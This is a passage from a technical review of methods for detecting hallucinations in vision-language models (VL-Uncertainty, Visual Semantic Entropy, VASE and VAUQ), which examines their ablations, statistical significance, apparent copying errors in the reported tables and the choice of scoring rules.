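| MMMU | 825 | 54.4% | 57.9% | −1.5 to 6.7 points |
| ScienceQA | 2,017 | 72.8% | 75.4% | 0.3 to 13.9 points |

The gains on open questions are large for some models and small for others. On MM-Vet, detection accuracy rose by 11.0 points for LLaVA-NeXT-7B and 10.1 for InternVL2-8B. LLaVA-1.5-13B, InternVL2-1B and LLaVA-NeXT-13B gained only two, three and four correct detections respectively, out of 218 questions. LLaVA-Bench is so small that one question changes accuracy by 1.7 points.

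On ScienceQA, nine of the ten models gained 2.2 points or less, and four of those gained less than one point. Small gains are expected if the threshold seldom flags a multiple-choice answer, because both methods then score close to the VLM's own accuracy.

The multiple-choice results also appear to contain copying errors. On MMMU, the semantic entropy figures for the last five models repeat those for the first five in the same order (53.82, 54.91, 60.36, 52.61 and 50.18). At least five of the ten comparisons on that benchmark must therefore use the wrong figure for semantic entropy. This error may explain the one case where VL-Uncertainty did worse, InternVL2-26B on MMMU, as well as some of its gains.

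On ScienceQA, the odd figures are for GAVIE, an older method in which a second, stronger VLM scores each answer. GAVIE's reported results on the two LLaVA-NeXT models, 86.71% and 89.19%, are about 20 points higher than VL-Uncertainty's, although Zhang and colleagues say that their method outperforms its rivals throughout. Those figures would look normal for InternVL2-8B and InternVL2-26B, so two pairs of columns may be swapped. Both oddities appear in the first and revised versions of the paper.

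### Blur, rewording and both

Zhang and colleagues turned image blurring and question rephrasing on and off separately to measure the effect of each, using one model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, on MM-Vet. The last column converts their percentages into numbers of questions.

| Image | Question | Detection accuracy | Correct verdicts out of 218 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | 72.48% | 158 |
| Blurred | Unchanged | 77.06% | 168 |
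| Unchanged | Reworded | 74.31% | 162 |
| Blurred | Reworded | 82.11% | 179 |

The first row, ordinary semantic entropy, is the control, with the image and question unchanged. Blurring the image alone adds ten correct verdicts, rewording the question alone adds four, and doing both adds 21. Zhang and colleagues attribute the extra seven to an interaction between the two changes.

The gain of four questions from rewording could easily be luck. Even if those four were the only verdicts that differed between the two runs, all four would favour the same side by chance one time in eight. The gain of ten from blurring would be convincing only if no more than about 25 verdicts changed. The gain of 21 would pass the usual significance test unless more than about 115 of the 218 verdicts changed. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many verdicts changed, and they give a single figure for each setting,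 with no repeated runs.

A further test weakens the case for an interaction between blur and rewording. Zhang and colleagues kept the same five blur strengths and five rewording temperatures but paired them differently. Accuracy was 74.77% when they paired the two in reverse, from the weakest blur with the highest temperature to the strongest blur with the lowest. Random pairing gave 73.85%, and three other orders gave between 72.94% and 75.69%. All five results were below the 77.06% for blur without rewording.

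They attribute the drop to difficulty. In a mismatched order, every pair contains either a hard image or a hard question, so the model may get all five wrong in the same way and show no disagreement. In a matched order, it gets the easy pairs right and the hard ones wrong, and the contrast exposes its uncertainty. This could happen if the later rewordings were much harder than the earlier ones. But the language model rewrites the question under the same instructions each time, at temperatures of at most 0.5, and it's hard to see why the rewording at 0.5 should be so much harder to answer. Random variation between runs explains differences of this size at least as well.

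Some of the scatter also comes from the VLM's decoding method. Zhang and colleagues set additional decoding options for Qwen2-VL because, they say, its responses were otherwise identical. They don't say whether this was true even for the blurred and reworded inputs. If it was, blurring and rewording alone did not change the model's answers.

### How the question is reworded

The choice of rephrasing model made a larger difference than the choice between changing one input and changing both.

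| Rephrasing model | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 50.92% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 69.27% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 82.11% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.39% |

Very small models probably do badly because they may fail to keep the question's meaning. The fall at 7 billion parameters is harder to explain. Zhang and colleagues say that larger models add unnecessary details to the question, but a model that follows instructions better should also be better at keeping the meaning. The 73.39% result is again lower than the result with no rewording.

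There is another possible explanation for the smallest model's accuracy of near 50%. The experiments used Qwen2.5 to reword the questions, to decide which answers meant the same and, on the open benchmarks, to mark the VLM's original answers as right or wrong. Zhang and colleagues describe the comparison as one of rephrasing models, but they don't say whether they kept the 3-billion-parameter model for the other two tasks. If they changed the model for all three, each row of the table has its own clusters and its own correctness labels. The smallest model's result could then be due to its inability to mark answers and have little to do with rewording.

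Even in the standard setting, a small language model labels each answer as matching the reference or not. A figure of 82.11% is how often the threshold agrees with those labels. Zhang and colleagues don't report checking the labels against human judgement.

They also varied the instructions for rewording. "Please rephrase it" gave 72.48%, the same as with no changes at all. Three longer versions that specified what to vary and what to keep gave 75.23%, 77.06% and 78.90%, and the version they adopted, which asks for a "semantic-equivalent variation", gave 82.11%. They conclude that mentioning semantic equivalence explicitly helps. But the version that scored 78.90% also told the model to leave the meaning unchanged, so it's doubtful that the term itself explains the seven-question difference.

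Accuracy shows no clear trend with the temperature used to reword the question either. It was 76.61% when the five temperatures ran from 0.01 to 0.05. With higher maximum temperatures, it was 74.31% at 0.25, 82.11% at 0.5, 78.44% at 1.0 and 77.52% at 2.0. Zhang and colleagues see a peak at moderate temperatures, but accuracy was higher in the lowest range than in the second lowest.

Changes that damage the question did worse than rewording, as their theory predicts. Swapping two words gave 74.77%, replacing one gave 71.56%, deleting one gave 70.64% and inserting one gave 67.43%. This is some evidence that keeping the meaning matters, because if any change worked, a scrambled question should do as well as a careful paraphrase. Dropping a fifth of the words fits the theory less well, because it harms the meaning more than deleting a single word but scored nearly four points higher, at 74.31%.

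### Choosing settings on the test questions

All of these comparisons used the same VLM and the same 218 questions as the headline result, and Zhang and colleagues mention no separate questions for choosing the settings. They report 45 alternatives to the final design, including the tests of image operations and blur strengths, and the final design beat them all. The best alternative scored 78.90%. The median was 73.85%, only three questions better than sampling the unchanged input, though they expected many of the 45 to fail.

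Trying many settings on the same questions and keeping the best one tends to overstate its accuracy, because its high score is partly luck. As a rough estimate, suppose the verdicts on a third of the 218 questions depended on a coin toss. Accuracy would then vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 2 points. If all 46 settings had a true accuracy of 74%, the best of them would be expected to score about 78%. Luck could therefore account for about half of the gap between 74% and 82%, and some of the rest could be a real advantage of blur with careful rewording.

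The other nine models are a better test because they weren't used in the ablations. Their average gain on MM-Vet was 6.1 points, compared with 9.6 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, so the improvement in detection accuracy doesn't come only from the choice of settings.

### Flagging every answer

A method that flagged every answer would score the same as the VLM's error rate. Zhang and colleagues do not state that rate, so the 82.11% score for LLaVA-1.5-7B means little on its own.

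GAVIE's detection accuracy for LLaVA-1.5-7B on MM-Vet was 23.39%, far below the 50% expected from a coin toss. This is probably because GAVIE passed nearly every answer and most of the answers were wrong. In the basketball example, it passed the wrong answer with a score of 80 out of 100. If GAVIE passed every answer on MM-Vet, then exactly 76.61% of them were wrong, and flagging every answer would have given 167 correct verdicts. VL-Uncertainty gave 179 correct verdicts, 12 more than flagging everything would have, and semantic entropy gave 158, 9 fewer.

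This is only an inference, but one can check the arithmetic without knowing how GAVIE behaved. Reversing its verdicts would give a detection accuracy of 76.61% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. On MM-Vet, the reversed verdicts would beat VL-Uncertainty for three of the ten models, by as much as 13 points for InternVL2-26B. An accuracy in the sixties or seventies is evidently not hard to reach on this benchmark.

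When most answers are wrong, a method can also raise its accuracy by flagging more answers. Suppose 77% of a model's answers are wrong. A program that flags 60% of them as wrong at random will be right 55% of the time, and one that flags 90% at random will be right 72% of the time. Blurring the image and rewording the question are meant to make the answers vary, so they should produce more splits with three or more meanings, and therefore more flags, on both right and wrong answers.

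The shared threshold makes this worse. Zhang and colleagues used a threshold of 1 for both methods, but semantic entropy may have needed a lower one because answers sampled from an unchanged input naturally vary less. Seifi and colleagues point out that using detection accuracy assumes the right threshold is already known. In their own comparison, they choose the threshold separately for each model and method, using a sample of up to 60 questions from each benchmark. They also report AUROC, which needs no threshold.

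Zhang and colleagues' (2024) histograms for MM-Vet show higher scores for wrong answers than for right ones, so the scores carry some information about correctness. They did not report an AUROC, though they could have computed one from the same data.

*Uncertainty-o* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from largely the same group, does report it. The paper extends the method to video, audio and three-dimensional scans, and uses a wider range of changes, including rotation and altered brightness. On MM-Vet with an InternVL model, the method's AUROC was 0.635, compared with 0.606 for semantic entropy. With GPT-4o, a commercial model, the figures were 0.561 and 0.528, not far above chance.

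## Adding noise to the image alone

VL-Uncertainty's score mixes uncertainty about the image with sensitivity to the wording of the question. Huy and colleagues designed Visual Semantic Entropy (published June 2026) to measure only the uncertainty about the image. They add faint random noise to the image, keep the question word for word, and measure how much the answers differ in meaning. They argue that random decoding on an unchanged image varies the answers too little when the model has confidently misread the image, and that rewording the question produces variation that has little to do with the image.

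### Confident representations and uniform answers

A VLM divides an image into patches and turns each one into a visual token, a list of numbers that passes through the same layers as the words. After the last layer, the language model head converts the numbers at the current text position into probabilities for the next word. Huy and colleagues also apply the head to the visual tokens, a technique called the logit lens. If the head gives nearly all the probability to one word, the entropy at that patch is low. They average the entropy over all patches to get the visual entropy, and treat a low value as a sign that the model is confident about what it sees.

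The researchers compared the 20% of images with the lowest visual entropy to the 20% with the highest. When the model answered wrongly about an ambiguous image with low visual entropy, its sampled answers mostly agreed, so semantic entropy was low too. Adding noise to the image raised semantic entropy, and it also did so when the researchers set the cut-offs at 10% or 30%.

They repeated the test on two benchmarks designed to mislead models. In VILP, the wording of a question suggests an answer that the image contradicts. VLMs Are Biased shows altered versions of familiar things, such as an animal with an extra leg. The p-value is the probability of a rise in entropy at least as consistent across questions as the one observed, if noise had no effect on entropy.

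| Benchmark and model | Average rise in semantic entropy | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| VILP, Qwen2.5-VL | 0.1625 | 0.0203 |
| VILP, Gemma3 | 0.0939 | 0.0238 |
| VLMs Are Biased, Qwen2.5-VL | 0.0750 | 0.0360 |
| VLMs Are Biased, Gemma3 | 0.0923 | 0.1057 |

All four averages rose, and three of the rises pass the usual 0.05 threshold. None would pass the stricter 0.0125 threshold often used for a set of four tests, though four rises out of four are better evidence than any one alone. The rises are also small. If one of ten identical answers changes its meaning, entropy goes from 0 to 0.33 nats, which is twice the largest average in the table. A rise also helps detect errors only if it is larger for wrong answers than for right ones, because adding the same amount to every score would leave AUROC unchanged.

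Visual entropy is an indirect measure of confidence because developers usually train a VLM to predict text, and that training doesn't require the head to produce a sensible word at an image patch. *Looking Beyond the One* suggests a somewhat different explanation for answers that agree too much. It examines questions where an image supports several valid answers, and finds that with default decoding, models' answers understate the ambiguity even though their internal states contain signals of it. Huy and colleagues instead place the problem in the representation of the image itself.

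Sampled answers sometimes vary more. Seifi and colleagues drew ten samples per question, which fell into few clusters on multiple-choice tests but into 5.6 on average on MM-Vet's open questions. Lack of variety is therefore a bigger problem when the model has few answers to choose from, or on particular images like the one with the pouch, than on open questions in general.

### Crossing wordings with images

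Huy and colleagues paired every rewording of a question with every altered copy of its image to find out whether the wording or the image affects the answer more. This gives a grid of answers with one row per wording and one column per image copy. They then clustered the answers by meaning. Text purity is high when answers in the same row fall into the same cluster, and image purity is high when answers in the same column do.

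In the earlier example of the umbrella and the rucksack, "holding" might get "umbrella" on every copy of the photograph and "carrying" might get "rucksack". Each row would then be uniform and each column mixed, so text purity would be higher than image purity. If instead the noise on one copy hid the umbrella, and every wording got "rucksack" on that copy and "umbrella" on the others, the columns would be uniform and the rows mixed.

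For Qwen2.5-VL, text purity was 54.3% and image purity was 38.8%, so the wording predicts the answer better than the copy of the image does. Several of the grids that Huy and colleagues show have horizontal stripes, because the answer changes with the wording but not with the image. VL-Uncertainty can't reveal this pattern because it pairs each rewording with only one blurred image, which gives just the diagonal of such a grid.

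The comparison depends on how strong the two changes are. Huy and colleagues measured their strength with a separate embedding model that represents an image and its question as a single list of numbers. On the three benchmarks they tested, rewording the question moved this representation about four times as far as adding noise to the image did (0.063 against 0.014 on MM-Vet, for example). They conclude that a reworded question is no longer close to the original. But they chose the strength of the noise, and with heavier noise or lighter rewording, the two purities might have been closer or in the opposite order.

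The experiment shows that much of the disagreement in a joint method can come from the question's wording. A high score from such a method is therefore weak evidence that the image is ambiguous. It may still be good evidence that the answer is wrong, which is what most users want to know.

### Wording as a sign of error

Variation in a model's answers predicts errors if it is greater for wrong answers than for right ones, however large it is overall. Variation caused by wording would make a score worse if it affected right and wrong answers equally. But when a model gets little information from the image, its answer may also change more easily with the wording, in which case this variation would help predict errors.

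In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) turned off random decoding and made small changes to either the image or the wording. For both kinds of change, answers that stayed the same were much more likely to be right. On NaturalBench, a set of simple but tricky questions about photographs, more than 60% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers stayed the same through every change to the image, and more than 60% through every rephrasing. About 50% stayed the same through both. If the two kinds of stability were unrelated, we would expect a figure nearer 40%, so the same questions tend to be sensitive to both kinds of change.

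In *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested a version of MedGemma on 861 questions about chest X-rays, each with about five paraphrases. The model's predictive entropy indicated which answers would change when the question was paraphrased, with an AUROC of 0.823. Answers therefore tend to change where the model is already uncertain. These changes are informative, but a user who can see the model's probabilities may learn little more by rewording the question.

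A changed answer can be a sign of error even when paraphrasing leaves overall accuracy the same. In pathology, *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) found that paraphrasing changed between 8% and 23% of the answers of four systems but had no detectable effect on their accuracy. Suppose that 20 answers out of 100 change and accuracy stays exactly the same. The system must then have got as many of those 20 questions right before the change as after it. If each question has only one right answer, it can't have been right both times on any of them, so at most 10 of the 20 original answers were right. For a system that is right 70% of the time overall, a changed answer would therefore be a warning that the original may be wrong.

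Huy and colleagues' benchmark results also show that rewording the question gives some information about whether an answer is correct. They tested Khan and Fu's method, which changes only the question, on AOKVQA, a set of questions about photographs that require common sense or outside knowledge. Its AUROC ranged from 0.602 to 0.734 across five models. But it beat ordinary semantic entropy for only one of the models, and was close to chance on VILP, at 0.515 and 0.540. Khan and Fu's questions are also unusual, because a model writes them to fit the original answer.

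A direct test would compare ten careful rewordings of the question, each with the unchanged image, to ten noisy images, each with the unchanged question, using the same temperature and scoring rule. Huy and colleagues don't report such a test. Zhang and colleagues tested rewording alone, but it beat repeated sampling by only four questions out of 218. The purity experiment gives good reason to doubt that rewording measures visual ambiguity, but it doesn't establish how well rewording predicts errors.

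### From ten answers to a score

Visual Semantic Entropy makes ten copies of the image and adds to every pixel in each copy a separate random number from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255, so this looks like light grain. The VLM answers the original question once per copy, at a temperature of 1.0.

All ten copies have noise of the same strength, whereas VL-Uncertainty's blur gets gradually stronger. Huy and colleagues object to mixing strengths because the score gives every answer equal weight. An answer to a badly degraded image then counts as much as one to an image that is nearly identical to the original. They want the score to describe uncertainty about the image the user supplied, so they stay close to it. (They also tried other noise strengths, other image operations and noise confined to part of the image.)

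The program then measures the distance between every two answers with DeBERTa, a small language model trained to recognise implication. Hierarchical clustering uses these distances to group answers with the same meaning. Each cluster gets a prototype, which is the member with the smallest total distance to the others. If *w*ₖ is the share of answers in cluster *k*, *p*ₖ is its prototype and *d* is the distance, the score is

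*u* = Σ *w*ₖ *w*ₗ *d*(*p*ₖ, *p*ₗ), summed over all *k* ≠ *l*.

This is the average distance between the prototypes of two answers picked at random, where the same answer can be picked twice. Ecologists call this formula Rao's quadratic entropy and use it to measure the diversity of species in a habitat.

For example, suppose the ten answers are "pouch" six times, "bag" three times and "pocket" once, with distances of 0.3 between pouch and bag, 0.5 between pouch and pocket, and 0.6 between bag and pocket. The sum counts each pair twice, once in each order, so the score is

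2 × (0.6 × 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.6) = 2 × (0.054 + 0.030 + 0.018) = 0.204.

If the answers were "pouch", "umbrella" and "dog" in the same proportions, with a distance of 0.9 between each pair, the score would be 0.486. Discrete semantic entropy is 0.90 nats in both cases because it doesn't measure how different the clusters are.

The new score also depends less on the number of clusters. Shi and colleagues consider semantic entropy's dependence on this number its main fault. Suppose all clusters are the same size and at a distance of 1 from each other. Going from two clusters to ten more than triples semantic entropy, from 0.69 to 2.30, but less than doubles the prototype score, from 0.5 to 0.9.

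As with VL-Uncertainty, the score leaves out the original answer, so it misses cases where the new answers agree with each other but not with the original.

Two of the rival methods also allow for degrees of similarity, but without prototypes. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (2025) introduced semantic nearest neighbour entropy (SNNE), which compares every answer with every other and gives most weight to the closest matches. SNNE needs no clusters and includes semantic entropy as a special case. Huy and colleagues object that it is sensitive to differences in wording between answers that mean the same thing. A prototype avoids this problem because it represents its whole cluster.

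*Kernel Language Entropy* (2024) puts the similarities between answers into a matrix and calculates the entropy of the matrix's eigenvalues. The entropy is low when the answers all mean the same thing, because one eigenvalue makes up nearly all of the total, and high when they are unrelated, because the total is spread over many eigenvalues. In the version that Seifi and colleagues tested, a pair of answers scores 2 if each implies the other, 1 if only one implies the other, and 0 if neither does. "Pouch" and "bag" would therefore count as partly related, whereas semantic entropy treats them as completely different.

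### Results on five benchmarks

Visual Semantic Entropy has the highest AUROC in every comparison that Huy and colleagues report. The table covers AOKVQA, OKVQA (written OK-VQA above) and MM-Vet. The "Best rival" column gives the best method other than theirs.

| Benchmark and model | Semantic entropy | VL-Uncertainty | Best rival | Visual Semantic Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOKVQA, Qwen2.5-VL | 0.702 | 0.756 | 0.774 (kernel language entropy) | 0.783 |
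| AOKVQA, Gemma3 | 0.732 | 0.715 | 0.732 (semantic entropy) | 0.778 |
| AOKVQA, LLaVA-NeXT | 0.622 | 0.616 | 0.651 (SNNE) | 0.724 |
| AOKVQA, Qwen3-VL | 0.746 | 0.706 | 0.772 (kernel language entropy) | 0.798 |
| AOKVQA, InternVL3.5 | 0.775 | 0.781 | 0.781 (VL-Uncertainty) | 0.792 |
| OKVQA, Qwen2.5-VL | 0.758 | 0.731 | 0.758 (semantic entropy) | 0.767 |
| OKVQA, Gemma3 | 0.703 | 0.702 | 0.703 (semantic entropy) | 0.715 |
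| OKVQA, LLaVA-NeXT | 0.685 | 0.695 | 0.729 (average token entropy) | 0.749 |
| OKVQA, Qwen3-VL | 0.790 | 0.731 | 0.790 (semantic entropy) | 0.799 |
| MM-Vet, Qwen2.5-VL | 0.716 | 0.659 | 0.758 (SNNE) | 0.781 |
| MM-Vet, Gemma3 | 0.722 | 0.693 | 0.740 (SNNE) | 0.778 |

On the 1,145 AOKVQA validation questions that Huy and colleagues used, the margins over the best rival run from 0.009 to 0.073. If 30% of the answers were wrong, an AUROC near 0.78 on that many questions would have a standard error of about 0.016. The leads on Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5 could therefore easily be luck, while those on Gemma3 and LLaVA-NeXT probably aren't. MM-Vet has only 218 questions, so the standard error is about twice as large, and either lead there could be luck.

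OKVQA is a better guide to the method's typical advantage than AOKVQA. It has 5,046 test questions, and Huy and colleagues compared distance functions and noise settings on AOKVQA, which may have improved the method's results there. On OKVQA, the method beats the best rival on all four models, by 0.009 to 0.020. The improvement looks real but small, and for three of the four models the runner-up is ordinary semantic entropy on the unchanged image.

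VL-Uncertainty does better than semantic entropy in only three of the eleven rows. Zhang and colleagues found that it had a clear advantage on MM-Vet when measured by detection accuracy at a fixed threshold, but here, measured by AUROC, it does worse there for both models. Huy and colleagues suggest that repeated sampling works well on MM-Vet because its questions mainly test reasoning and few of its images are ambiguous.

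Kernel language entropy is missing from the MM-Vet comparison, although Seifi and colleagues found it the best method on that benchmark, with an average AUROC of 0.81 over twelve models, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. Those averages come from a different set of models, so they can't show which method would have performed best here.

The widest margin and the narrowest both come from VILP, one of the two benchmarks with misleading images.

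| Benchmark and model | Semantic entropy | Visual Semantic Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| VILP, Qwen2.5-VL | 0.535 | 0.650 |
| VILP, Gemma3 | 0.660 | 0.665 |
| VLMs Are Biased, Qwen2.5-VL | 0.728 | 0.826 |
| VLMs Are Biased, Gemma3 | 0.700 | 0.776 |

On VILP, repeated sampling is barely better than chance for Qwen2.5-VL, and adding noise to the image helps a good deal. The noise makes almost no difference for Gemma3. On VLMs Are Biased, whose images are designed to test reliance on memory, VL-Uncertainty came second for Qwen2.5-VL at 0.783. That method also rewords the question.

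The high scores on VLMs Are Biased are surprising because a model that always answers from memory should give the same wrong answer whatever noise the program adds. An AUROC of 0.826 means that the wrong answers varied more than the right ones, so the image must have had some influence on many of them. When shown a dog with five legs, a model may lean towards answering four because most dogs have four, yet still detect enough of the fifth leg for a little noise to change its answer.

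The method can miss wrong answers that stay the same when noise is added, and Huy and colleagues give an example of a wrong answer with a low score. They also show a right answer that got a high score, where the image was so ambiguous that the model probably guessed. Such a case lowers the method's AUROC, although a user might well want a warning about a lucky guess.

### Noise and scoring rule

Visual Semantic Entropy differs from semantic entropy in both the image and the scoring rule. Huy and colleagues tested the two changes separately on AOKVQA. For each scoring rule, the control is sampling on the original image.

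| AUROC on AOKVQA | Semantic entropy, original image | Semantic entropy, noisy images | Prototype score, original image | Prototype score, noisy images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.702 | 0.761 | 0.711 | 0.783 |
| Gemma3 | 0.732 | 0.775 | 0.745 | 0.778 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.747 | 0.788 | 0.762 | 0.798 |

Adding noise to the image raises AUROC by about 0.05 on average, with either semantic entropy or the prototype score. Switching from semantic entropy to the prototype score raises it by only about 0.01, with or without noise, so roughly four-fifths of the total gain comes from the noise. A user who already runs semantic entropy could get most of the benefit just by adding noise to the images.

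Huy and colleagues report that noise also improves SNNE, by as much as 0.095, but the starting values for two of the three models don't match those in the paper's main results.

| SNNE on AOKVQA | Original image, component test | Original image, main results | Noisy images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.700 | 0.744 | 0.720 |
| Gemma3 | 0.651 | 0.700 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.747 | 0.747 | 0.757 |

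This looks like a copying error. The main results list SNNE values of 0.744 for Qwen2.5-VL, 0.700 for Gemma3 and 0.651 for LLaVA-NeXT, in that order. The component test lists 0.700 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.651 for Gemma3, so each has the value of the next model in the main results. A separate test of distance functions also has 0.744 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.700 for Gemma3, which supports the main results.

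With those values, noise lowers SNNE's AUROC on Qwen2.5-VL by 0.024. Noise still raises SNNE's AUROC on Gemma3, but by 0.046, about half the reported gain. The gain on Qwen3-VL is unchanged at 0.010. The claim that noise consistently improves existing scores then holds for semantic entropy but not for SNNE.

The choice of distance function matters more than either component. When Huy and colleagues replaced DeBERTa with the cosine distance between sentence embeddings, the full method's AUROC fell from 0.783 to 0.685 on Qwen2.5-VL and from 0.778 to 0.657 on Gemma3. Both results are lower than the AUROC of ordinary semantic entropy on the original image. A model trained on implication is better at separating contradictory answers, such as the open and closed door. BERTScore, which compares texts word by word using a language model's representations, reached 0.754 and 0.720.

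They did not test kernel language entropy with noisy images. On the original images, it scored 0.774 for Qwen2.5-VL, well above the prototype score's 0.711. If noise improved it by 0.02, it would overtake Visual Semantic Entropy on that model, but the result for SNNE shows that such a gain isn't guaranteed. On LLaVA-NeXT, kernel language entropy scored only 0.541, so it would have to improve much more.

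## Removing the visual evidence on purpose

Light noise and careful rewording leave the visual evidence in place, so they may not reveal that a model calls a green banana yellow because bananas usually are. Hiding the banana tests this more directly. If the model still answers "yellow" with the same confidence, its answer probably depended little on the photograph.

If the answer changes when part of the image is removed, the model was using that part, but it may have misread it. A model that mistakes a rolled-up umbrella for a walking stick will lose confidence when a mask covers the umbrella, just as a model that recognized the umbrella would. Removing evidence can therefore find answers that depend little on the image, but it works as a general test for errors only if right answers depend on the image more than wrong ones do.

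In *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation*, Hoche, Brellmann and Franchi (2026) ran several VLMs on OK-VQA with and without the image and compared their internal representations. On average, removing the image changed the representations more when the answer was correct and confident than when it was wrong or uncertain.

### Contrasting two sets of answers

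Vision-Amplified Semantic Entropy (VASE) is a method for questions about medical scans. It comes from Liao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Amplified Semantic Entropy for Hallucination Detection in Medical Visual Question Answering*, who see a dilemma in changing such images. A strong change may hide signs of disease, and a model that leans on the wording of the question may not react to a weak one. Their method uses both:

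1. The model answers the question about mildly changed copies of the scan, which should still show everything a doctor needs. The shares of these answers in each semantic cluster form a distribution, *P*.
2. The model answers the same question about a copy badly distorted with noise. These answers give a second distribution, *P*′, over the same clusters.
3. The program contrasts the two distributions by calculating (1 + α)*P* − α*P*′, where α sets the strength of the contrast.
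4. The entropy of the result is the VASE score, and a high score marks the answer as doubtful.

Suppose seven of ten answers about a mildly changed chest X-ray mean pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) and three mean atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung), so the semantic entropy is 0.61 nats. With α set to 1 for illustration, the VASE score depends on how ten answers about the distorted X-ray divide between the same two meanings.

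| Distorted X-ray: effusion, atelectasis | Shares after the contrast | Entropy in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.33 |
| 7, 3 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.61 |
| 9, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.69 |

In the top row, giving the model a clear view of the X-ray raises the share of "effusion" from 50% to 70%. The contrast exaggerates this shift, so the answer looks more reliable. In the bottom row, the model answers "effusion" more often when the X-ray is barely visible. The visual evidence counts against that answer, so the score rises to the maximum for two clusters.

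The subtraction doesn't always produce probabilities. If the model answered "effusion" only twice for the distorted X-ray, the result would be 1.2 and −0.2. It would then need a further step such as a softmax, which converts any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. With two clusters, a softmax changes the scores but keeps their order.

### A fixed answer still passes

Removing the evidence should catch the middle row, where the distortion makes no difference to the answers. But VASE gives this row the same score as ordinary semantic entropy, because when *P* and *P*′ are identical, (1 + α)*P* − α*P*′ equals *P*. The contrast therefore suppresses nothing here, although Liao and colleagues told the conference's reviewers that it suppresses answers driven by language priors (what the model expects from the text alone), since these will be similar in *P* and *P*′.

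The problem is worst when the model gives the same answer every time. If every answer about both versions of the X-ray is "effusion", the score is 0, the best possible. A model that answers "effusion" for every X-ray would therefore always pass. VASE can adjust the score when the answers already vary, but it can't detect a wrong answer that the model gives every time.

A score that flagged answers with a small distance between *P* and *P*′ would catch the fixed answer. It would also flag every answer that the model got right from general knowledge, and VASE does not flag those.

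A senior reviewer objected that a good image encoder (the part of a VLM that turns pixels into tokens) should be robust to mild changes, so an answer that stays the same after them doesn't prove that the model is relying on language. The objection applies less to heavy distortion, but even then a large effusion may remain visible through the noise.

### Results for VASE

Liao and colleagues tested VASE on two medical VLMs, CheXagent and LLaVA-Med, using questions from VQA-RAD and from MIMIC-Diff-VQA, which covers chest X-rays. They used GREEN, a model trained to grade radiology text, to identify wrong answers. In a user study they cite, GREEN's scores agreed with radiologists' judgements better than several other automatic measures did. But GREEN can't grade answers about non-radiology images, such as pathology slides, which limited the choice of datasets.

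VASE did slightly better than semantic entropy on both datasets. One reviewer put the largest gain in AUROC at 1.3%. Liao and colleagues report that VASE beat VL-Uncertainty by 2.09% in AUROC, and by 2.56% in a measure that averages GREEN's scores over the most confident 1% of answers, the most confident 2%, and so on up to all of them. If the two AUROC figures are comparable, VL-Uncertainty did worse than plain repeated sampling here, as it did in most of Huy and colleagues' tests.

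Liao and colleagues argue that VL-Uncertainty's blur, with a radius of up to 1.4, can destroy the fine detail needed to diagnose a collapsed lung. In the published exchange, a reviewer replied that they had not tested this claim, either by checking how the blur affected the model's predictions or by asking doctors to read the blurred images. Liao and colleagues were also asked to test each kind of mild change separately, which they left for a later version.

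Sampling answers about two versions of the image takes a lot of compute. *Deterministic Hallucination Detection in Medical VQA via Confidence-Evidence Bayesian Gain* (2026) reports that this requires more than 20 sampled answers and a separate model to judge whether they match. Its own method uses three passes through the VLM and estimates how far the image supports the answer from the probabilities of the answer's words. *VIHD* (2026) keeps semantic entropy but, while the model generates its answers, intervenes in the layers where visual information dominates.

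### Masking the regions that matter most

*VAUQ* (vision-aware uncertainty quantification; Park, Oh and colleagues, 2026) also requires no sampling. It takes a single answer and measures how much less certain the model would have been without the most important parts of the image.

The program starts with the model's greedy answer. At each token, it computes the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which measures the model's uncertainty. It then averages these entropies over the answer to get *H*(full image). Semantic entropy instead measures disagreement between complete answers.

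The program uses the model's attention weights to choose which regions to mask. For each patch of the image, it adds up the attention from every token of the answer, across all heads in a range of middle and later layers (10 to 25 in LLaVA-1.5-7B). It then masks the patches with the highest totals. The setting *K* is the percentage of patches to mask. Park and colleagues used *K* = 60 for LLaVA-1.5-7B on two of their four benchmarks, which makes the "core region" more than half of the image.

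The program doesn't paint over the pixels. Instead, it blocks the model's attention to the selected patches and recalculates the entropy for the same answer, which gives *H*(masked). The model doesn't have to write a new answer, so this step is quick. The image-information score is

IS = *H*(masked) − *H*(full image)

and the final score, where higher means less reliable, is

*s* = *H*(full image) − α × IS.

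Here is how this might work for two answers, with α = 0.6.

| | *H*(full image) | *H*(masked) | IS | *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Umbrella", read from the photograph | 0.40 | 1.20 | 0.80 | −0.08 |
| "Yellow", said of a green banana from habit | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.17 |

Ordinary entropy would rank "yellow" as the safer answer because the model was more certain of it. VAUQ reverses this ranking because masking the banana hardly changes the model's certainty. VASE has no equivalent penalty for a confident answer that doesn't depend on the image.

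VAUQ can also give a misleading score, because entropy measures how uncertain a model is but not which answer it favours. Suppose a better model correctly calls the banana green, with an entropy of 0.20. Once the program masks the banana, the model defaults to "yellow" and is as sure of it as the other model was, with an entropy of 0.25. The score is again 0.17, even though the image completely determined the answer "green". Masking would have sharply lowered the probability of the original word "green", so a score based on that probability would separate the two cases.

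The method requires more access than most others in this report. It needs the full set of next-token probabilities, the attention weights, and a way to block attention inside the model, which rules out nearly all commercial systems. VASE needs only the model's answers, if each cluster's share is calculated by counting the answers in it.

### Results for VAUQ

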